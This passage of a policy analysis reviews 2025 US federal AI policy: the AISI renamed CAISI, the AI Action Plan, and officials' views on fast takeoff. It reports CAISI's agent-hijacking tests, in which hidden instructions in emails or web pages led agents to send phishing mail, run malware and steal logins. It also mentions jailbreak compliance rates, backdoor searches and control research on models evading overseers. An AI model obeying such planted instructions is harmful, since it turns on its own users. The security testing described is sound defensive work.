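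OMB presented both as ways to speed up adoption, but it kept much of Biden's system. Agencies still needed a chief AI officer and a public inventory of their AI uses. OMB merged Biden's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into one, "high-impact" AI, a term Biden had used in his national security framework. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it and assess its likely effects. The agency then had to monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

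OMB dropped Biden's separate requirement to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. In M-25-22, it told agencies to favor American-made AI and avoid depending on a single vendor.

These memoranda cover civilian uses such as deciding on benefits, and have little to do with frontier models escaping control or automating research. They are relevant here because Trump's officials went through a Biden policy line by line, removed what they considered ideological, and kept most of the testing. That is hard to reconcile with a general rejection of safeguards.

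### The end of the chip export rule

On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's worldwide licensing rule for advanced AI chips, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule until a formal rescission and a replacement were ready. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The same day, Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on a tour of Gulf states that wanted large numbers of American chips.

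The department kept trying to deny chips to China. Its announcement came with guidance warning companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American ones. In April the administration had also begun to require a license for selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Trump's officials therefore still thought it worthwhile to limit China's computing power, which makes sense if they expected AI to become considerably more important.

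The withdrawn rule had also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so dropping it removed one of the few legal protections for the technology that Vance had promised to safeguard. The department withdrew the whole rule for commercial and diplomatic reasons. If it had explained why the control on weights in particular was unnecessary, its reasoning might have revealed what officials expected of future models.

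### Would Biden's rules have entrenched large firms?

In Paris, Vance said that the companies demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those already ahead in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The economic reasoning is sound, because compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and testing staff, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb and a startup may not. A rule that costs both the same amount can therefore strengthen the larger company.

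The suspicion also had some basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency license the most capable models.

But the argument fits EO 14110 rather badly. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations, and a training run that size probably cost around $100 million in computing power at the time. Few if any of the startups and graduate students whom Vance wanted to protect would have reached it. Companies that reached it had to report to the government but did not need its permission to proceed.

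The case is stronger for models trained mainly on biological data, for which the threshold was a thousand times lower. At the same prices, a training run at that threshold would have cost around $100,000, which a university laboratory or small company could afford. As computing became cheaper, smaller developers would also have reached the main threshold unless the Commerce Department raised it, but Biden had told the department to update the thresholds regularly.

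Brundage accepted that governments should be wary of industry capture, and said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. In answer to Vance, he said that large technology companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks in the very near term. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the summit, which he thought was well protected from industry influence. More than a hundred people had contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Brundage added that company leaders were still warning of risks under Trump, even though they had little to gain from doing so.

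His second point is less convincing than his first, because warnings about powerful AI can also impress investors. Warnings from independent scientists are a better reply. A company may want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger, so Vance's question about motives helps in deciding how to write a rule but does not settle whether one is needed.

### No forecast in the case for change

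Trump's officials did not issue a new forecast of AI progress with any of these acts. They said oversight would slow innovation, protect large firms, promote an ideology or alienate friendly countries. In the earlier formula, these are all arguments about c, the cost of oversight. The officials did not argue that p, the probability of a fast takeoff, was low.

That omission is weak evidence that officials had not concluded that dangerous AI was decades away. If they had, it would have been a convenient argument for dropping Biden's rules, and Vance could have made it in Paris. Instead he told his audience there that AI was one of the most promising technologies in generations. But Trump had promised before the election to revoke EO 14110 and did not need a forecast to justify doing so, so officials could have held almost any belief about takeoff without mentioning it.

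The timing also suggests a change of priorities. Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day and signed its replacement on his fourth, before his advisers had begun the review that might have shown how the old measures were working. Hendrix and Lennett (2026) write in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* that the White House considered the success of American technology firms vital to both the economy and national security. Officials could hold that view regardless of when they expected AGI.

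## June to December 2025: the institute is renamed and given new tasks

Through May 2025, Trump's officials had mostly said which of Biden's AI policies they were ending. Then, on June 3, Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks.

Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the planned name kept the word "safety". One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Officials would hardly have put "safety" in a draft name if they had concluded that AI safety was a mistaken idea. The final name is therefore poor evidence of a settled view about the dangers of AI. It lasted only until autumn 2026, when the body became CAISSI.

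### Lutnick's statement beside the memorandum

The table compares the tasks in the Commerce Department's statement with AISI's duties in section 3.3 of NSM-25, which the White House had issued seven months earlier.

| Subject | AISI under NSM-25 | CAISI under Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Primary contact for AI developers | Primary contact for industry |
| Testing by agreement | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, timing not mentioned |
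| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Listed | Listed |
| Autonomy, and automating the development of dangerous models | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression | Listed, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security |
| Yearly report to the president | Required | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Capabilities, adoption, hidden flaws, foreign influence |
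| Regulation abroad | Not assigned | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on US technology |

Most of the institute's everyday work continued. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies, lead unclassified tests and work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments. Lutnick did not say that testing should happen before release, but the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute early access to their models.

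Lutnick dropped the whole list, including privacy and discrimination, which is consistent with NIST's changes to its consortium's research agreement in March. Dropping freedom of expression, which Biden had told testers to consider where appropriate, is more surprising because Lutnick complained in the same statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His complaint also doesn't fit AISI well, since the institute could neither regulate companies nor censor them.

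CAISI's new tasks included looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Searching for one in a Chinese model requires some of the same methods as searching for concealed goals in an American model. Lutnick asked for the search only in foreign models, which suggests he was thinking of sabotage by a rival government rather than a model that deceives its own developer.

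The commerce secretary could not repeal a presidential memorandum, and NSM-25 was still in force, so the institute was still formally required to maintain the ability to test for "system autonomy". But its staff would probably have followed the newer instructions from the head of their own department.

### Can the risk of a fast takeoff be "demonstrable"?

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". Whether that phrase excludes a fast takeoff depends on what somebody has to demonstrate.

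If only harms that have already happened count, a fast takeoff is excluded by definition, because nobody can point to one until it is under way. But that reading would also exclude biological weapons made with the help of an AI model, and Lutnick listed biosecurity. He presumably meant something weaker, such as a dangerous ability that testers can show in a laboratory.

On that reading, part of the takeoff risk qualifies. Testers can measure whether a model is able to do an AI researcher's work, as AISI tried to do in 2024 with Claude and o1, though they cannot observe in advance whether AI-run research would keep accelerating. AISI's biology tests were hardly more conclusive about real-world risk. If the quality of the available tests had been the only criterion, automated AI research would have belonged on Lutnick's list about as much as biology.

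His choice is defensible, since a small office could sensibly begin with hacking and weapons. Pathogens have killed millions of people and hackers have shut down hospitals, so testers need to establish only that AI makes such attacks easier. With fast takeoff, both the ability and the chain of events supposed to follow from it are unproven.

Waiting for proof is risky because the proof may come late. An official who checked Anthropic's figures on automated research only each March would have found almost nothing in 2026 and not seen the sharp rise of the next five months until 2027. In a fast takeoff, that delay could use up most of the time available to respond.

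Officials who follow such a rule act as if a fast takeoff were impossible until a test shows otherwise, whatever they privately expect. The phrase therefore indicates how much proof Lutnick wanted before acting, but it says little about whether he expected a fast takeoff.

### The race in the AI Action Plan

On July 23, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. In it, three of his advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race.

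Trump's advisers argued that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. To win the race, they wanted to export American chips, models and applications together, build power plants and speed up adoption. They thought slow adoption by large organizations, more than any shortage of models, was holding AI back. All of this suits a long contest for market share at least as well as a sprint to AGI, which would make sense if takeoff were fast and the first country to start a self-improvement loop gained a lead that nobody could close.

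The plan does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. The nearest passage is about science. The advisers wrote that general-purpose models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" and could accelerate discovery, but that AI's predictions would be of little use unless scientists could also run more experiments. This is a standard argument for expecting slow takeoff, but the advisers were applying it to science in general.

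Their proposal for automated laboratories listed engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but not AI research, whose experiments run on computers and whose results could produce a better automated researcher. Elsewhere they wrote that future breakthroughs might transform AI as large language models had, without suggesting that AI systems might make them.

Other recommendations show that the advisers expected AI to become much more powerful. They wanted military data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". The Defense Department would arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. A new research hub at the Labor Department would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", even though the introduction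 said AI would complement people's work, not replace it. CAISI would join the intelligence agencies in gathering information on foreign frontier AI projects.

These preparations are better evidence of what officials believed than their talk of a race, and they are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI would soon plateau. But the government could not have learned from any of them whether an American company had begun to automate its own research. Biden's officials had left the same gap. In August, Sacks, the signatory with the most direct responsibility for AI, publicly rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff.

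### What the plan asked of CAISI

More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations involve CAISI, from helping write standards for secure data centers to advising on how agencies should respond when AI systems fail. Unlike NSM-25, the plan sets no deadlines for this work. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

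The most important task for frontier AI was to evaluate the best models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The advisers wrote that these models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and gave cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as examples.

They also offered a reason for testing American models that Biden had not emphasized. They argued that because the United States was ahead, the dangers in its own models showed what adversaries would soon have. A government that cared only about beating China could accept this argument whatever its views on AI regulation, because it makes safety tests useful for gathering intelligence.

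The plan is less restrictive than Lutnick's statement about evidence. It covers risks that may appear in the near future, which are not yet strictly demonstrable, and the advisers also promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". Lutnick may have chosen his phrase mainly to reassure companies, in which case it did not reliably indicate what CAISI could examine. Still, the advisers did not restore autonomy or automated AI development to the list of examples.

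The AI Action Plan came closer to addressing a fast takeoff in a passage on how models work. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), robustness against attack, and "AI control systems". AI safety researchers often use "control" for methods that would prevent harm even from a model trying to evade its overseers. The plan did not define the term, and it gave military reliability as the reason for the program. Work on control would be valuable in a fast takeoff, but the recommendation does not show that the program was intended to prepare for one.

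People who had worried about the administration's attitude to safety liked much of the AI Action Plan. Bullock (2025) listed the section on testing frontier models first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought many of the provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus, but expected more conflict over the proposals to limit funds for states with burdensome AI laws and to buy only "objective" language models.

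### CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic

After the renaming, CAISI kept working with both companies that had signed agreements in 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with the institute for more than a year to evaluate its models in cyber, chemical-biological and "other national security-relevant domains".

In July the two also tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out computer tasks for its user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take remote control during a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute separately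 tested GPT-5's and ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse and found more than a dozen weaknesses.

This security work was useful and produced a quick, visible result. It was narrower than AISI's tests of Claude and o1 because it examined how an outsider could attack a product. A hijacked agent does harm on someone else's instructions, so the test provides little evidence about what a model could do by itself.

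NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents the collaboration as a task Trump gave CAISI in the Action Plan, but the partnerships were almost a year old when the plan came out. NIST acknowledges that its work on agent hijacking predated CAISI's evaluation of Chinese models. That work produced one of the evaluation's most widely reported results.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

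CAISI released that evaluation on September 30. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

The largest differences were in security. In simulated environments, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to obey malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so even the higher one could be low. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with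 8% for the US models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI reported that one US model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. The result was striking because DeepSeek was famous for cheap AI, but it depended on the choice of US model and on prices at the time.

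Lutnick credited Trump's Action Plan for the report and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI, however, cautioned that its measurements had known "methodological limitations" and said it was not claiming that any model was superior overall, according to MeriTalk.

Scores CAISI published in December show why the caution was justified. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released on November 6, and repeats the earlier results for comparison. Each number is the percentage of tasks a model solved.

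| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
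| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on every benchmark. Its lead was wide in hacking but less than one percentage point in general knowledge. The comparison with gpt-oss supports Lutnick's claim least. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight (anyone can download and run it), and DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks.

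CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description is debatable for CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also scored higher than GPT-5 on one of the mathematics benchmarks. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. A month after release, people had downloaded Kimi a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage.

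### Was the evaluation fair?

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the September report a "political hit piece". He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the dispute, but some of his objections are reasonable.

He pointed out that CAISI's report gave no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models, the kind of hidden malicious behavior that both Lutnick and the Action Plan had warned about. CAISI did find that other people could easily misuse or hijack the models. This matters to a company deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek, but it is not evidence of Chinese sabotage.

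Hartford also argued that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training, and that older American models might have done just as badly. AISI's own work gives him some support, because less than a year earlier it had found that most publicly known jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two tests used different methods and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that American developers had only recently reduced some of the same weakness in their own models.

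Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is only partly right. He asked why CAISI had not tested other open models such as Meta's Llama, and suggested that weak safeguards were common to open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American open model that Hartford called very easy to jailbreak, but one American open model is a small sample for deciding whether weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

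He also objected to the private benchmarks, because outsiders cannot reproduce the results. But developers cannot train their models on private questions, deliberately or by accident. Using both kinds of benchmark, as CAISI did, is a sensible compromise.

CAISI's later work makes the charge of deliberate bias harder to sustain. After CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, NIST published scores that put the model ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a science benchmark and two mathematics contests. The measurements in September were less one-sided than the choice of what to test and Lutnick's commentary, which accounted for most of the political slant.

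### Did the renaming change the job?

On the day of the announcement, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the institute's primary role appeared to be "more or less the same". It described the renaming as one of several cases in which a Biden policy had continued under different rhetoric, along with the use of federal land for data centers. MeriTalk similarly reported that the change would add an emphasis on innovation without abandoning safety concerns.

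A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the change was real. Carvão is a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the other two were Harvard students. They contrasted AISI's founding premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" with what they called the accelerationism of Lutnick's statement. In their view, a focus on security is easier to measure but may be too narrow, because safety also includes long-term and catastrophic risks.

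They linked the new mission to a request from OpenAI. In March 2025 the company had asked the White House to reimagine AISI as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, which would spare companies a patchwork of state laws. The request is weaker evidence for that link than it looks, because NSM-25 had already made AISI the main contact for developers under Biden. Lutnick did not need OpenAI's suggestion to keep that role, and he had no power to override state laws.

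Carvão and his coauthors also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. They classed fewer than half (41%) of submissions from large technology companies as accelerationist, while about 94% of civil society groups stressed the public interest and responsible AI. They concluded that the administration had ignored civil society, though the commenters were not a representative sample of the public.

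CAISI's record over the following six months supports the trade press's account of how the institute worked. It stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and its access to American models, and continued a line of security research that AISI had begun. However, PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements to match CAISI's directives.

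The record supports Carvão and colleagues' account of the institute's purpose. In late 2024, AISI published detailed scores for two new American models, including scores for their ability to do AI research. In the second half of 2025, CAISI's main published evaluations were of Chinese models, and Lutnick used the first of them to promote American products. The December evaluation covered hacking, software, science and mathematics, but did not test autonomy or AI research. CAISI may have tested American models for these abilities privately, since OpenAI's phrase "other national security-relevant domains" could include them. If it did, it no longer published the results.

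These two readings are compatible, because the same staff can use the same methods on different models for a different purpose. The change Carvão and colleagues describe is also a change in priorities. A government that wanted to sell more American AI would have had reason to commission the DeepSeek report whether it expected takeoff to last six months or thirty years.

OpenAI later adopted the more flattering account of continuity between the two administrations, calling CAISI "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". At the time, OpenAI was arguing for a single national safety regime built around CAISI, which would be simpler for the company than answering to many states.

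## What Trump officials said about takeoff in 2025

The orders and plans that Trump's officials issued between January and July 2025 contained no forecast of how fast AI would progress. David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, came closer to giving one in a post on X on August 9. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many users found it disappointing.

### Sacks's case against "rapid take-off"

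Sacks wrote in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post and reprinted it on Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks thought events had gone the opposite way. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which he said should be impossible if one of them had achieved rapid takeoff. Models were also specializing in areas such as coding and mathematics, instead of one becoming all-knowing.

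He still saw strong improvement in quality and price, which he called "the stuff of great engineering". He described the situation as "Goldilocks", with five major American companies competing at the frontier and startups building specialized products on top of their models. Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that it was unclear which five he meant, and named eight American companies doing frontier work.

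Sacks also argued that AI still needed people, because models could not set their own goals, required heavy prompting and produced work that someone had to check. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

He added that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Near the end of the post, he gave the example that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended, so his caveat was mostly about market concentration. He did not say what he would conclude if AI systems began to do most AI research while several companies stayed level with one another.

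### What close competition can show

Sacks' evidence counts against one scenario, in which a single company's models improve so quickly that nobody else can keep up. If a company had reached that point before August 2025, its rivals could hardly have overtaken it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* drew this narrower conclusion, that the fear of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched.

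The same evidence says much less about how fast the whole field will move. Suppose that the capability of the best models doubles every D months, and that the second-best company is L months behind the leader. The leader's advantage is then

2^(L/D)

The table uses invented numbers.

| Second company's delay (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 1.2 times |
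| 1 month | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 1 month | 8 times |

The two companies look equally close whether the delay is three months and the doubling time is twelve months, or the delay is one month and the doubling time is four months, although the field is moving three times as fast in the second case. Someone who sees similar scores can infer that the delay is short compared with the doubling time, but not how long the doubling time is.

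This arithmetic gives Sacks some support. If the delay stayed at three months while progress accelerated, a large gap would open between the leader and its followers, so a very fast takeoff already under way would probably have been visible. But followers might also catch up sooner, since researchers change jobs and companies learn from one another's releases. Catching up would be harder if the leader kept its best models for its own research.

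Scores can also cluster because a benchmark is too easy to separate good models from better ones. In CAISI's comparison, for example, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 had almost the same scores in general knowledge but very different scores in hacking.

Timing weakens the inference further, because until AI does most of the research, companies could compete closely whether or not a fast takeoff lay ahead. Suppose the invented official from earlier, who puts the probability of fast takeoff at 0.2, would expect close competition in 2025 with probability 0.8 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.9 if it is not. Seeing the competition should lower the official's estimate only to about 0.18, still well above the 0.1 at which that official would give up oversight. *AI 2027*, the scenario Sullivan had shared widely, placed its intelligence explosion in 2027, so the ranking of companies in August 2025 could not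 have refuted it.

Specialization is even weaker evidence. A system that is excellent at coding and mathematics but mediocre at everything else might greatly speed up AI research. A self-improvement loop also doesn't require a model that sets its own goals, because a developer can tell it to build a better model. Sacks's point about verification was stronger. People limit the pace if they have to check every result, and in August 2025 they usually had to, but he gave no reason to expect this to last.

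He also made a political argument for competition in the post. He thought the most likely dystopia was a "marriage of corporate and state power", in which the government used companies' safety teams to censor people. Having several strong companies makes that harder, but it also leaves each of them less able to slow down, which would be a serious problem if they all began to automate their research at about the same time.

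### Did Sacks change his mind?

Sacks was skeptical of AI regulation long before he joined the White House. In April 2023, the panel on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, discussed ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone had told to destroy humanity. Co-host Chamath Palihapitiya wanted a new agency to review AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Sacks replied that they were making AI sound more powerful than it was, but added, "I believe it will be that powerful." He objected that it was too early to regulate the technology and that nobody yet knew how. Buchanan later defended the Biden administration's caution in much the same way.

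Sacks returned to the subject in office, around May 30, 2025, in the All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He acknowledged "some nonzero risk" that AI would grow into a superintelligence beyond human control, and said he thought about this all the time. But he put the risk of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30%, and said the risk from uncontrolled superintelligence was probably much lower. When another host described his aim as reaching AGI before China, Sacks said he didn't know if he would frame it "around AGI specifically". He preferred to talk about lighter regulation, more data centers and the largest possible market for American technology.

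On the economy, Sacks repeated a question he attributed to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about whether people who predicted huge job losses also believed the economy would grow by 10% a year. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years. Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, involves doubling output in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. If Sacks found 10% implausible, he presumably doubted that even a slow takeoff was near. Marcus's guess in March 2025 that Sacks thought AGI was imminent therefore looks doubtful.

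Sacks's comparison between China and superintelligence was incomplete because he gave probabilities without comparing the harms. A 3% chance of disaster can matter more than a 30% chance if the disaster would be more than ten times as bad. His better argument was that neither EO 14110 nor Biden's chip export rule would have prevented the most extreme risks. In terms of the earlier formula, he was claiming that b, the harm oversight would avert, was small. He was partly right, since a reporting requirement cannot stop a model from escaping control, but officials might learn of a danger from a report in time to respond in another way.

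He argued that the government would have to react if AI caused widespread disruption to jobs, but called expanding its role beforehand a power grab. Like Buchanan's willingness to wait, this position is safer if takeoff is slow.

Sacks seems to have formed his view of regulation before he took office, and he had a new argument for it after the summer 2025 models came out. His confidence changed most between May and August. In May he called superintelligence a legitimate worry that people had exaggerated, and in August he announced that the doomers had been wrong.

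He also took a growing interest in who was spreading the worry. In May he had described a network linking donors from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), former Biden officials and Anthropic. He noted that Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, another Biden official, had joined the company. Fortune (2025) reported that by November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

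Such connections may help explain why people hold a forecast, but they don't show that the forecast is wrong. The same applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist whose firm, according to Lichtenberg, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

### Krishnan and the disappointment over GPT-5

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks, who had mainly attacked the idea of a fast takeoff. After GPT-5 came out, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

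One product launch was weak evidence for such a strong claim. GPT-5 was only a modest advance on o3, which OpenAI had released in April, but it was far better than the original GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI had released several models in between, so users saw the improvement in small steps. The company had also designed GPT-5 to be economical to run, so it was a poor indicator of the best model OpenAI could build. In July, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

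Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but GPT-5 could not have disproved the idea that AGI would arrive within five years. Calling the idea of imminent AGI "harmful" was a separate judgment about its effect on policy, which someone could share while thinking AGI quite likely.

People in the industry had also become less eager to talk about AGI. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August he was saying the term was not useful. Officials who had relied on companies' forecasts therefore had some reason to revise their own. Any such revision would have come too late to explain the revocation of EO 14110, the renaming of AISI or the Action Plan.

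### Vance's slow change and Wright's Manhattan Project

Vance had given his view of the pace in May, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would cause a profound economic revolution while Vance was in office. Vance replied that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs had survived the cash machine. Douthat remarked that this implied slow change compared with other predictions, and Vance agreed that it was "a relatively slow pace of change".

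This is better evidence than Vance's Paris speech because Douthat asked him directly and Vance had considered the opposing case. Douthat's previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who discussed *AI 2027* in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance had not listened to the episode but said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Sullivan had read it too, and neither man seems to have adopted its account of a fast takeoff as his main expectation.

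The comparison with bank tellers would fail if AI could learn every task in a job, which is what AGI would mean. Cash machines took over only one part of the tellers' job and left people to do the rest.

Vance was more concerned about other effects. He worried that chatbots would give lonely teenagers a substitute for human relationships, and that people might wake up "very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". Someone can expect slow economic change and still fear sudden harm, since a model could become very good at hacking long before it transformed the economy.

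Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The loss d in the earlier formula represented this argument for racing. The argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so Vance could make it while still expecting slow change.

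Energy Secretary Chris Wright sounded more urgent. At Los Alamos in February 2025, he called AI "the next Manhattan Project", spoke of an "incredibly fast-moving scientific pace", and said coming second would be harrowing, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. At Oak Ridge later that week, he said AI was reaching critical mass and would change the world "in the next several years", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

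The comparison suggests a secret government program to build AGI before a rival does. The bipartisan US-China commission had proposed something similar in November 2024. Wright was at Oak Ridge for a much more modest event, where more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying out commercial AI models. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he linked winning the race to "energy dominance" and did not mention AGI.

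He repeated the comparison in a July post, quoted in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*, that called the AI race "the second Manhattan project". A few weeks later, Sacks wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building", a reference to the physicist who led the original project's laboratory at Los Alamos. Wright was stressing the importance of winning, while Sacks was dismissing fears of an apocalypse.

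In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The department was to build a platform on which AI agents could test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The officials behind the order evidently expected AI to do useful scientific work fairly soon. But the program was meant for discoveries in fields such as energy and materials, so it is weak evidence that anyone expected AI to accelerate its own development.

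Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said more about who should control AI than about how fast it would advance. In September 2025, he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralized control over AI. A government could hold that position whether it expected a fast takeoff, a slow one, or none at all.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan before leaving the White House in August, took automated research more seriously than Sacks did in his post. In early 2026, Ball wrote in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, that the leading American labs had begun to automate much of their research and engineering. He was no longer an official by then, so his view is not evidence of what the administration believed, but it does show that someone could work on the plan and also expect AI to speed up AI research.

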